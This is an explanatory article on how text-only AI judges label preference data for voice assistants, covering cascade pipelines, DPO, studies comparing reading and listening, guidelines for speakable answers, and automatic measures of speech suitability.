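# Text-based AI judges and answers unsuited to being spoken aloud

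## How does a model that only reads text come to grade spoken answers?

A voice assistant, such as Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant, is software that takes a spoken request and answers it aloud. Newer assistants run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers improve these models with many thousands of comparisons, each between two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. People can do the marking, but another language model now often does it. When that model works only from the written words, without audio, it is called a *text judge*.

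A text-only judge suits a chatbot, because the user reads the answer too. The user of a voice assistant hears it once, in order, at the pace of a synthetic voice, and what suits a reader does not always suit a listener. According to *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), language models tend to give verbose answers with bullet lists and parentheses that work badly as speech. Text judges also have biases, including towards length and formatting. A text judge's labels could therefore plausibly lead to an assistant that is tiresome to listen to, though it is much less certain that the effect is large in practice.

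### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

*WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, describes the classic design, a cascade of three programs. Speech recognition (ASR) turns the recording of the user into a transcript. A language model reads the transcript and writes an answer. Text-to-speech (TTS) software then turns that answer into synthetic speech. In one variant, the recogniser is replaced by a speech encoder, a network that converts sound into numbers the language model can process directly. The language model then has access to the user's tone as well as the words, but it still answers in text.

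In end-to-end speech models, text is no longer the central link because the core model takes in and produces representations of speech itself. Many still produce text anyway. Moshi, a model from the research lab Kyutai that can listen and talk at the same time, generates text in step with its own audio. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) explains that this improves the wording.

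The cascade is still in use. LiveKit's *Voice agent architecture*, a vendor's guide, calls a streaming version of it the standard for voice agents in production. In this version the three stages overlap, which can cut the delay before an answer from 2–4 seconds to less than one. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, lists a chained pipeline alongside two more integrated designs. It advises developers to choose the audio design first and then plan everything else as they would for text.

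Suppose someone in a kitchen asks, "How do I descale a kettle?" Here are two made-up answers that a language model could pass to the synthesiser. The first looks like ordinary chatbot output:

```
### How to Descale a Kettle

1. **Mix the solution:** Combine white vinegar (250 ml) and water (250 ml).
2. **Boil:** Pour the solution into the kettle and bring it to the boil.
3. **Soak:** Switch the kettle off and leave the solution inside (30–60 min).
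4. **Scrub:** Empty the kettle and wipe off any loose scale with a soft sponge.
5. **Rinse:** Fill with fresh water, boil and discard (2–3 times).

**Note:** In hard-water areas, repeat every 4–8 weeks. Citric acid (1 tbsp per 500 ml) also works and leaves less smell.
```

The second is meant for the ear:

> Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, and let it sit for half an hour. Then pour it out and boil fresh water in it twice to clear the taste. Shall I tell you how often to do it?

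A voice that skips the symbols and expands the abbreviations would begin the first answer roughly like this: "How to descale a kettle. One. Mix the solution. Combine white vinegar, two hundred and fifty millilitres, and water, two hundred and fifty millilitres. Two. Boil." It would go on in that manner for 105 words, which take 42 seconds at 150 words a minute. The second answer has 45 words and takes 18 seconds, and the user can stop there or say yes. (Pauses would lengthen both.)

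Some speech engines read formatting symbols aloud. In *Removing formatting in an LLM response*, a thread on the forum for the home-automation project Home Assistant, one user complains that the Piper engine says "asterisk asterisk" where other engines stay silent. This is only an anecdote, but the first kettle answer contains 24 asterisks and three hashes, and a voice that pronounced each of them would need about 53 seconds.

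Developers can filter text before it reaches the synthesiser. Pipecat, a software framework for voice agents, had a filter called *MarkdownTextFilter*. According to its documentation, Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings and bold type, "would sound unnatural if read aloud". The function that replaced the filter strips the marks for bold type, headings and code but, by Pipecat's description, leaves the sequence of letters and digits intact. It would delete all 27 symbols from the kettle answer and none of the 105 words.

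### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A capable language model could produce either kettle answer, and preference training changes how likely each one is. The training data consists of *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to the same request and a label that marks one as better.

The older method has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise before proposing a shortcut. In the first stage developers fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer $y$ to a request $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

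$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half and a two-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 0.88. Developers adjust the reward model to make the labels they collected as probable as possible. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

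The shortcut is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the best possible solution to the second stage multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, this expresses the reward through probabilities. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the request. Two answers to the same request share that term, and since only the difference between scores matters, it cancels. What remains is a quantity to minimise:

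$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the other one ("l" for loser).
- $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
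- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training.
- $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference: a larger value holds it closer.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

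For the kettle pair, if the label makes the numbered list $y_w$, training makes the list more probable relative to the three spoken sentences, and the opposite label does the reverse. The objective is the same whether the labeller listened to the two answers or read them, so the model can learn about suitability for speech only from the label.

In speech models, $y$ can include sound as well as words. In Wu and colleagues' early experiments with Moshi, using the probabilities of both text and audio gave unstable training and poor results, so they kept only the text part and divided each log-ratio by the length of the answer. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly report that, for pairs about the content of answers, training on the text alone gave the strongest and steadiest gains. They used separate pairs, with identical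 wording on both sides, to improve the sound of the voice.

### Why the labels come from a language model

The first reason is money. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on human labels with training on labels from a language model. To get the model's labels, they gave it instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the context and two candidate answers, then asked which answer was preferred. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the replies "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates can sway the result, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

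Human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline that had been fine-tuned on example answers but not on preferences, 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels the figures were 73% and 64%, and raters showed no clear preference when they compared the two methods directly. In a test of harmlessness, 88% of replies were harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. These are good results for AI feedback, but the tasks were written, so the results don't establish much about whether a model's judgments would match those of people who listen to the answers.

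AI feedback has since become a default method at this stage of training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A 2026 statistical review with the same title describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that an AI does. It then matters how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and how its bias affects the trained model. Using a text-based judge for spoken answers also replaces listening with reading.

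Speech also makes human labels dearer. A reader can skim two answers, while a listener has to sit through them. Wu and colleagues call human listening "intractable at scale", and Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Align-SLM*, a project at Amazon, give its cost in time and money as their reason for automating the labels. Hearing both kettle answers once takes a minute. One version of Wu and colleagues' dataset has 154,301 pairs, and at a minute each, one listener would need about 2,570 hours, or 64 weeks of full-time work. (Their pairs need not be as long as the kettle pair, so take this as an order of magnitude.)

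Text judges are also convenient. In a cascade, the answer exists as text before anyone hears it, so developers can do all the preference training on text with the tools and strong judges they already have. If a system produces only audio, a speech recogniser can supply a transcript. *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes transcribing the speech and giving the transcript to a text judge as the predominant way to evaluate speech-to-speech models. A *cascaded label* is a preference label that a text judge gives to a spoken answer based on its text or transcript.

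### Before synthesis and after recognition

A text judge can read a spoken answer at two points. It can take the text *before synthesis*, as the language model composed it, or the transcript *after recognition*, once a voice has spoken the answer and a recogniser has written it down again. The words are nearly the same at both points. The layout is not. For the written-style kettle answer the difference is roughly this:

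| Feature of the answer | Text before synthesis | Transcript after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and asterisks | All 27 visible | Gone, unless the voice pronounced them |
| Numbered steps | Five separate lines | Numbers in running text |
| Quantities in brackets | Visible as brackets | Quantities remain, brackets mostly vanish |
| Length | Full | Full |
| Slips by the voice | Absent | Wrong words, mixed with the recogniser's own errors |
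| Pace and tone of voice | Absent | Absent |

A judge at the first point can therefore reward a heading or bold type that no listener will notice. At the second point it mostly can't, but it can still reward length, density and the wording of a list. At both points the judge has only text, so it can't hear how long a 42-second answer feels.

Lin and colleagues' project is the clearest case of a judge reading a transcript of speech. Their speech model works without text, so its output contains no Markdown for the judge to see. Given about three seconds of recorded speech, the model generates several continuations, and a synthesiser turns each into sound. The recogniser Whisper transcribes the sound, and a small language model, Mistral 7B, scores each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it is as a continuation. High-scoring continuations become preferred answers and low-scoring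 ones become rejected answers, with a separate check that filters out empty repetition.

Arora and colleagues used a text judge both before speech synthesis and after transcription. To build training pairs, they had their model write ten candidate texts for each turn of a recorded telephone conversation. A large text judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then scored the candidates from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the dialogue. This produced 51,100 pairs. To test the trained system, they synthesised its answers, transcribed them with Whisper and gave the transcripts to a smaller judge from the same family. If the model tended to format its answers, the formatting could therefore affect the training labels but leave little trace in the test.

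Other pipelines mix the two. Wu and colleagues collected live conversations between users and Moshi, transcribed both sides, and had the text judge Mistral Large 2 score the replies on seven criteria, including helpfulness, safety and talking over the user. When the content of a reply scored badly, the same model wrote a better one, which a synthesiser then spoke. Each of these pairs therefore contained a rejected reply that was originally spoken and a preferred reply that was originally written.

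Ge and colleagues reused labels from UltraFeedback, a text dataset of 64,000 instructions, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. They removed mathematics and code, cleaned out special characters, and converted the answers to audio with seven speech synthesisers. They then used the original ratings to decide which recordings beat which. Because GPT-4 rated the answers before the clean-up, a recording may have won partly because of formatting that was since removed.

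## What do listeners object to that readers accept?

Listeners object mainly to an answer's length and the amount of information it contains. People find the same answer about equally relevant, helpful and correct whether they read it or hear it in a synthetic voice, but they call it too long more often when they hear it. The average difference is modest, and for some answers it is reversed.

### Why listening is harder

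A reader who only wants to know how long to leave the vinegar in the kettle can skip to the third step of the written-style answer. A listener has to sit through 49 words first, which takes about 20 seconds at 150 words a minute. According to *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, speech is harder to scan than text because it comes in a fixed order and doesn't last.

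González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, cite research on learning that found people tend to recall less of what they hear than of what they read, and that for some listeners a second hearing helps less than a second reading. They also report that listening wears out concentration. One study they cite found that listening material works best at 30 seconds to two minutes long. That was in a learning setting, and they think the limit may be much shorter for someone on the move or distracted. People may also remember the first and last items of a spoken list better than the middle ones, though *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, describes this as an open problem.

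Clinton-Lisell (2021) pooled 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no reliable overall difference between reading and listening comprehension. Reading led by 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Its advantage was slightly clearer (0.13) when readers set their own pace and larger (0.36) on questions that required inference, but it had none on questions about what the text literally said. So a listener will probably understand each step of the kettle answer, but is more likely to have trouble skipping a step, checking a quantity or putting two facts together.

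Density also affects how easily listeners follow speech, and its effect depends on speed. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which 200 students heard one-minute clips from a Spanish radio station. They had the most difficulty with dense items at 210 words a minute and with sparse items at 150, a pace they rated as slow. Slowing the voice down may therefore not fix a bad spoken answer.

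In 1948, Chall and Dial published a study on predicting how well listeners understand newscasts, and in 1966 Fang published an "easy listening formula". *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* cites both in support of a high correlation between ease of listening and Flesch Reading Ease, a readability score based on the length of words and sentences. If that holds for chatbot answers, plain words and short sentences suit listeners as well as readers, and a text-based judge that rewards them helps both. Their preferences are more likely to conflict over how much an answer contains and how it is laid out.

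### The same answers, read and heard

The most direct comparison is a survey in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, started with Dolly-15K, a public collection of requests written by people. They removed requests that people were unlikely to speak aloud, such as those asking for code or a long piece of writing, or those with a document to summarise. They picked 80 of the remaining requests at random, had GPT-4 answer them, and turned the answers into speech with Amazon Polly, a commercial synthesiser. Three annotators rated each spoken answer, for a total of 240 ratings.

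Every annotator did both a reading task and a listening task, in random order. In the listening task they saw no text, and the questions appeared only after the audio had finished. They scored answers on six criteria from 0 to 2. On length and informativeness, an answer lost as many points for having too much as for having too little.

| Criterion | Read | Heard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 | Not significant |
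| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 | None |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 | Not significant |
| Informativeness | 1.72 | 1.59 | −0.13 (p < 0.05) |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 | −0.26 (p < 0.01) |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 | −0.07 (p < 0.05) |

Of the low scores for length, 90% meant that the answer was too long, and 87.5% of the low scores for informativeness meant that it contained too much information. The mean listening score for length was 1.44, so between 28% and 56% of those ratings were below full marks, depending on how many were zeros. For reading, the range is 15% to 30%. Ease of understanding fell least of the three, which fits Clinton-Lisell's finding that people follow speech about as well as text.

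Readers and listeners agree on helpfulness, accuracy and relevance, the three criteria that AI judges are usually given. The researchers took these from current practice in evaluating language models and added the other three because they were interested in speech. Arora and colleagues and Wu and colleagues gave their text judges criteria similar to the first three. A judge could match listeners perfectly on those three and still fail to flag an answer that listeners found too long.

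*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, is an exception because its judge rates whether the detail is reasonable for someone who is listening rather than reading. A judge that simply picks the better of two answers also weighs length somehow, but if it sees only text and nobody mentions a listener, there is no particular reason to expect it to weigh length as a listener would.

This survey is too small to support strong conclusions. It covers one model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and single questions rather than conversations. The scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness were so close to the maximum that any difference would have been hard to detect. Filtering the requests probably made the answers more suitable for speech. On the other hand, annotators had to hear every answer to the end, whereas the user of a voice assistant can often interrupt. Annotators agreed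 least on length. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the listening ratings reached 0.98 for relevance but only 0.56 for length, so there may be no single length that suits everyone.

Voice products have also changed since the 2024 survey. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective interventions by language models, reports the length of replies in voice and text interfaces, with 30 replies for each. Claude's median was 76 words by voice and 217 in text, Gemini's was 44 and 404, and GPT's was 113 and 118. Grok's voice replies were about a ninth as long as its text replies. Three of the four vendors thus seem to have already dealt with the most obvious complaint, length, at least for the kind of prompt in that study, and the survey may overstate how long-winded their voice modes are now.

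### A longer explanation that helps readers and hinders listeners

González and colleagues measured whether long spoken answers harm listeners, which ratings of what people dislike don't show. They gave crowd workers 40 factual questions each, with answers from a question-answering system that was right half the time. Workers had to accept or reject each answer. They earned 15 cents for each correct answer they accepted and lost 15 cents for each wrong one they accepted.

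Some workers heard only the answer, and others also heard how confident the system was. Other groups heard the confidence score plus evidence from Wikipedia, either the sentence containing the answer (about 15 seconds aloud) or the whole passage (30 to 40 seconds). Separate groups read the same two kinds of evidence on a screen. Each condition had 75 workers.

| What the worker got | Correct decisions, read | Correct decisions, heard |
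|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Not tested | 57.2% |
| Answer and confidence | Not tested | 68.1% |
| With one sentence of evidence | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| With the whole passage | 77.6% | 70.4% |

With one sentence, listeners did as well as readers. With the longer passage, listeners scored about five points lower, a significant drop, and did not do reliably better than with the confidence score alone. Readers did slightly better with the longer passage, though that gain could be chance. The task may have exposed a weakness that ordinary comprehension tests miss, because checking an answer against evidence requires inference and often rereading.

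Over 85% of those who read the passage said its length was right, while nearly 65% of those who heard it said it was too long. The voice itself probably wasn't the cause, because more than 90% of participants rated its clarity as good or excellent. Yet at least 80% of participants called the responses helpful in every condition that offered more than the bare answer, including the spoken passage. The helpfulness ratings therefore didn't reflect a loss that showed up in both people's decisions and their views on length, which is a reason to be wary of the identical helpfulness scores in the Amazon survey.

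González and colleagues also wrote one-sentence summaries that took as long to say as the extracted sentence but included more information from the passage. Listeners got 71.3% of decisions right with these summaries, not significantly more than with the confidence score, and were more likely to call them long than they were the extracted sentences. The researchers attribute this to mental load, which they say increases with density as well as duration. If they are right, developers may gain little by fitting the same facts into fewer words.

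### Readers want depth, and listeners sometimes do too

Readers often want more detail. In *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), 484 people spoke to AI systems as they would to a voice assistant, but read the answers as text and chose between pairs of them. Of 100 sampled explanations for these choices, 31 mentioned the level of detail, generally in favour of specific, in-depth answers. In one arm of a health-chatbot study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), with 11 participants, people tended to scan long answers for the relevant parts but still said they valued the length. That makes sense if readers can skip text with almost no effort.

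The closest thing to a replication of the Amazon survey is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which randomly assigned 94 people to read or hear pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts and rate each answer from 1 to 100. Both groups rated longer answers higher, so listeners did not dislike length in general. The effect was about 40% larger for readers, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Listeners did not find the task harder than readers did, and they gave higher ratings overall.

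The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Amazon annotators judged whether a complete GPT-4 answer was too long, while Broukhim and colleagues compared pairs of answers with a median length difference of 103 characters, perhaps seven seconds of speech. A listener can like an extra sentence but still object to an extra paragraph. Also, in Broukhim and colleagues' main experiment, even listeners saw the earlier conversation as text. In follow-up groups that heard the earlier conversation too, the effect of length fell close to zero, but these groups had only 22 and 23 people, and nearly half of one group barely distinguished between answers.

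Readers and listeners picked the same winner on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Individual ratings were noisy, however, so this low agreement doesn't show that labels from readers are useless for speech. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers split people who had all read, or all heard, the same answers into random halves, and the halves agreed on the winner only about 55% of the time. Half-size groups are noisier than full ones, so this result doesn't show that noise alone explains the disagreement between readers and listeners. A separate test found that modality shifted preferences on particular prompts by more than chance would explain, with no consistent direction across prompts. The 53% is therefore a poor measure of how often listening changes which answer people prefer.

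The prompts with the largest disagreements suggest what can drive such shifts, though Broukhim and colleagues chose them for being extreme. When one user asked for "an interesting fact about fishes", readers preferred an answer with three elaborate facts (82 points to 48). Listeners preferred an answer with a single fact (91 to 58), and one complained that the longer answer went off course. When a film recommendation continued into invented dialogue, readers hardly minded the extra text, but listeners marked the answer down severely. Listeners were more forgiving than readers when a wrestling story broke off in the middle of its plot, because they enjoyed the telling and a missing ending is harder to check by ear.

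Listeners can also find an answer too short. In later comparisons in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, a model answered only "Portugal" when asked which nation once colonised Goa, and the listener preferred a longer reply with some related information. Another listener preferred a paragraph on how children can start sailing safely to one sentence giving the best age. Some details are necessary however long they take to say. *EVA-Bench* instructs its judge not to penalise confirmation codes, reference numbers and other specifics that the user needs to write down.

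In the study by González and colleagues, 78% of participants who gave usable feedback on the long spoken passage asked for shorter responses. With the shorter explanations, between 10% and 35% wanted extra detail only when the system was unsure of its answer. González and colleagues suggest starting with a concise explanation and letting the user ask for more, much as the spoken kettle answer ends with an offer to say how often to descale.

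## What do guidelines for spoken answers require, and how is compliance measured?

Guidelines for spoken answers give mostly the same advice on how to write text that a synthetic voice can pronounce. Their limits on length differ much more. Some allow one or two sentences, and one allows 200 words. Most available measures test pronunciation, so an answer can score perfectly and still be far too long.

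### Where the rules come from

Much of this advice comes from radio journalism. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* draws on two books about radio, Jonathan Kern's 2008 guide to audio journalism at the American broadcaster NPR and Jessica Abel's *Out on the Wire* (2015). Kern and Abel advise writers to use simple words, give each idea its own sentence and put the subject near the start. Writers should also avoid unnatural word order ("President Bush today told members of congress") and hyphenated adjectives such as "tech-heavy", and use names and numbers sparingly.

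The researchers combined this advice with their own survey, in which listeners had complained about length and excess information. The result was a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. It has six parts:

1. Speak colloquially, with simple words and sentence structures.
2. Avoid jargon, hyphenated adjectives, heavy alliteration and tongue twisters.
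3. Keep the answer compact without leaving out key information.
4. If a complete answer needs several steps, give only the first 3–5 and ask whether the user is ready for more.
5. Leave out parentheses, numbered or bulleted lists and anything else that a voice can't say.
6. Make the answer easy for a synthesiser to pronounce and easy for a listener to understand.

Parts 3 and 4 reflect the survey. The researchers added part 5 after testing drafts on 20 sample requests, and part 6 to cover anything they had missed.

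*Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) gives a longer list of 25 rules. The researchers used it to prompt small language models to act as a coffee shop assistant and as an assistant that explains recipes.

Other rules are for rewriting training data. The SII OpenMOSS Team built a speech model's training set from written questions and answers (*MOSS-Speech*, 2025). GPT-5 read each text and passed it unchanged, adapted it for speech or rejected it. *Audio Interaction Model* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rewriting step for written dialogues.

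Companies that sell voice technology also publish advice for developers. xAI's *Prompting Guide* for its Grok voice system advises developers to leave instructions about speaking rate or how the voice sounds out of the prompt, because the prompt controls only the words.

### Text that a voice can pronounce

There is little dispute that spoken answers should contain no visual formatting. Deepgram, a speech technology company, tells developers to ban Markdown, lists, headers and code, because a synthesiser may read a bold word as "star star important star star". Xie and colleagues remove visual formatting and write out numerals, abbreviations and symbols in full. Thonet and colleagues also exclude emojis, raw web addresses and email addresses, and require units to be written as words.

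The instructions in *MOSS-Speech* are more detailed about how to handle each element. GPT-5 summarizes a table in a sentence or two. It can keep a simple web address in spoken form ("google dot com") but must remove a complicated one. It puts short pieces of code into words ("this dot parse options") and rejects answers that are mostly code or advanced mathematics.

Some of these rules suit only one synthesiser. The OpenMOSS team's speech software can read simple formulas in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics, so the team's instructions require LaTeX even for a lone *x*. Thonet and colleagues want text that any synthesiser can handle, so they tell the model to avoid markup in ordinary utterances. An answer that follows one set of instructions can therefore break the other.

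Numbers cause a different conflict. Radio writers try to use few of them, and Thonet and colleagues advise against long identifiers. But a voice agent that looks up an order has to get the order number right. In its guide for the voice model gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI tells developers to have the agent read such numbers back digit by digit and wait for the user to confirm them. The radio rule doesn't apply here because radio listeners have nothing to confirm.

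### Sentences that a listener can follow

Most of the guidelines favour short, plain sentences, and both the radio writers and Thonet and colleagues ask for one main idea in each. Even the spoken kettle answer breaks the one-idea rule in its first sentence, which covers filling, boiling and waiting in 21 words.

Both sets of guidelines exclude the visual layout of a list but allow its items. The Amazon researchers' prompt rules out numbered and bulleted lists, but one of the sample answers in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* names five Asian capitals in a single sentence. Thonet and colleagues say to replace visual lists with spoken ones. A spoken list needs extra words to keep its items apart, and Thonet and colleagues explicitly ask for markers such as "first" and "however".

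The guidelines conflict over repetition. The instructions in *MOSS-Speech* favour clarity over brevity and permit "light redundancy", such as a restatement that begins "That means". They allow an answer to run slightly over its word limit to make room for this. The Amazon prompt and the vendors' guides favour brevity. Repetition can help listeners because they can't look back at a sentence they missed, but they also can't skip one they don't need. The right choice probably depends on the content. It makes sense to repeat the dose of a medicine but not an instruction to boil a kettle.

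The guidelines also differ on what should come first. For complex questions, the OpenMOSS team have GPT-5 put the reasoning before the answer. After a lookup, OpenAI advises giving the result first, then only the next useful action. A listener who hears the result first can interrupt as soon as they have what they need. Putting the reasoning first may suit the model better, because it generates words in order and can build its answer on the reasoning.

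### How much to say

The limits on length differ about tenfold.

| Source | Amount of content |
|---|---|
| Deepgram | One or two sentences per turn |
| OpenAI, sample prompt in an earlier guide | Two or three sentences per turn |
| OpenAI, guide for gpt-realtime-2 | One or two short sentences for a direct answer; one step at a time for troubleshooting |
| *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* | Compact; the first three to five steps, then a question |
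| Thonet and colleagues | No limit in the 25 rules; the rest of the prompt allows up to a short paragraph |
| *MOSS-Speech* | About 200 words, or up to 400 if the user asks for detail |

At 150 words a minute, 200 words take 80 seconds and 400 take two minutes and 40 seconds. The written-style kettle answer takes 42 seconds, so the OpenMOSS team's limit wouldn't shorten it. The Amazon prompt's limit on steps wouldn't either, because the answer has exactly five. If descaling counts as troubleshooting, an agent that followed OpenAI's guide would give the first step and stop.

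Much of the difference comes from the guidelines' purposes. Deepgram's advice is for live conversation, where long turns take longer to start and users tend to interrupt them. The OpenMOSS team wanted to keep as much as possible of existing datasets of written answers, and a 200-word limit preserves more of the original text than a shorter one would.

OpenAI also advises against just telling gpt-realtime-2 to "be concise". It recommends that developers explain what that means for each type of task. A product comparison, for example, should still cover the main differences, the trade-offs and who each product suits. This fits the evidence that listeners sometimes prefer the longer answer. The Amazon researchers' sample answers also vary in length. One gives the age of the Greek language in a sentence and offers to say more, while another takes 89 words, or about 36 seconds, to suggest what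 to ask a doula (a birth companion).

Models don't always follow these rules, so developers need to check the output. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* reports that GPT-4 produced lists or unpronounceable content in 13.6% of its responses, even with the six-part prompt and the sample answers. Thonet and colleagues gave all 25 rules to a model with four billion parameters and asked it the price of a slice of banana bread. It replied that the slice "costs $3.45", though the rules call for writing numbers as people say them and symbols as words.

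### Four simple counts

The Amazon researchers used five automatic measures, all of which work on text alone. One is the score from a reward model that they trained on the choices of people who had listened to pairs of answers. The other four are simpler.

**Word count** is the number of pieces produced by splitting the text at its spaces. The written-style kettle answer has 93 words by this method but 105 when spoken, mainly because "250" counts as one word but takes four to say. The method therefore undercounts the spoken words in answers with many figures.

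**Flesch Reading Ease** combines sentence length with word length:

$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The spoken kettle answer has 45 words, three sentences and 53 syllables, so its score is $206.835 - 1.015 \times 15 - 84.6 \times 1.178$, or about 92. The written-style answer, with its figures and abbreviations spelled out, scores 69 if each step counts as one sentence and 77 if every number and label counts as a separate sentence. The formula uses only averages and ignores total length, so the spoken answer repeated ten times would get the same score.

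**Dependency depth** measures how deeply a sentence is nested. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, links each word to the word it depends on, producing a tree with the main verb at the top. The depth is the number of links in the longest chain down from that verb. In "Then pour it out and boil fresh water in it twice to clear the taste", the longest chain has four links, from "pour" to "boil" to "clear" to "taste" to "the". Splitting the sentence into "Then pour it out. Boil fresh water in it twice. That clears the taste" reduces the maximum depth to two. The measure doesn't reflect whether the words are familiar or how many such sentences follow.

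**Non-vocalizable characters** are symbols such as brackets, hyphens, asterisks, hashes and dollar signs, plus anything outside the basic English character set. The written-style kettle answer has 41 such characters and the spoken one has none. GPT-4 averaged 35 per answer with a minimal prompt and 0.45 with the six-part prompt.

This last count is crude because it only checks for listed characters. When asked for three animals that lay eggs, one model answered "1. Chicken 2. Frog 3. Turtle". This numbered list scores zero because digits and full stops aren't in the set. "$3.45" and its spoken form, "three dollars and forty-five cents", both score one, the first for the dollar sign and the second for the hyphen. An average can also obscure occasional failures. GPT-4 averaged only 0.34 listed characters per answer in the set-up where it broke the rules 13.6% of the time.

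Listeners' preferences don't follow these four measures closely. The researchers trained the model Falcon on listeners' choices and gave it the prompt and sample answers. Listeners preferred it to the original Falcon, although its average answer grew from 45 to 51 words and its non-vocalizable characters rose from 0.5 to 0.8. The growth in length could be noise, since the original's average is uncertain by about ten words, but shorter answers clearly don't explain the preference. Reading ease improved from 50 to 70, which may partly explain it. With a second model, OLMo, the version that listeners preferred wrote much shorter answers with more deeply nested sentences. The reward model's score matched listeners' choices more consistently, but it exaggerated the trained models' lead over those that had only the prompt. The researchers conclude that their automatic measures can't fully capture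 which model people would rather hear.

### A score for patterns that trip up a voice

Thonet and colleagues use a more targeted measure. Their program searches an answer for six classes of pattern: runs of capital letters, numbers, web addresses, equations, symbols such as dollar signs and asterisks, and letters or digits joined by a slash, colon or full stop. It then calculates

$$s_k = w_k\left(n_k + 0.25\,\frac{m_k}{L}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{1 + L/200}, \qquad S = 5 - \frac{4R}{R+2}$$

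- $n_k$ is the number of matches for pattern class $k$, and $m_k$ is the number of characters they cover.
- $w_k$ is the weight of the class: 1 for web addresses and equations, 0.5 for the rest.
- $L$ is the length of the answer in characters, or 20 if the answer is shorter than that.
- $R$ is the overall risk, and $S$ is the final score. An answer with no matches gets 5, and the score falls towards 1 as matches pile up.

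For example, "The banana bread slice is $3.45." has 32 characters. The price matches two classes, as a number and as digits joined by a full stop, and the dollar sign matches a third. Each match adds slightly more than 0.5, for a total of about 1.54. Dividing the total by $1 + 32/200$ gives a risk of 1.32 and a score of 3.41.

Dividing by length is meant to stop small problems from adding up in long answers, but it also raises the scores of padded answers. Another of their models gave the same price in the same form, then mentioned a brown butter drizzle and called the slice a perfect pairing for a morning or afternoon treat. That answer scores 3.74 by the formula, higher than the shorter answer, even though the listener hears the same awkward price and more words.

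The kettle answer shows how little the score depends on length:

| Version of the kettle answer | Words when spoken | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|
| Written-style, with Markdown | 105 | 2.0 |
| Same, with asterisks and hashes removed | 105 | 2.9 |
| Same, with all figures and abbreviations in words | 105 | 5.0 |
| Spoken-style | 45 | 5.0 |

The patterns also miss some problems of pronunciation. They don't match brackets or lower-case abbreviations such as "tbsp". A model that Thonet and colleagues trained with their preferred method gave the price as "three point forty-five dollars", which scores a perfect 5 even though people don't say prices that way. The program also raises false alarms. It deducts points for the year in "March 4th, 2025", which Thonet and colleagues' own rule on dates gives as a good example.

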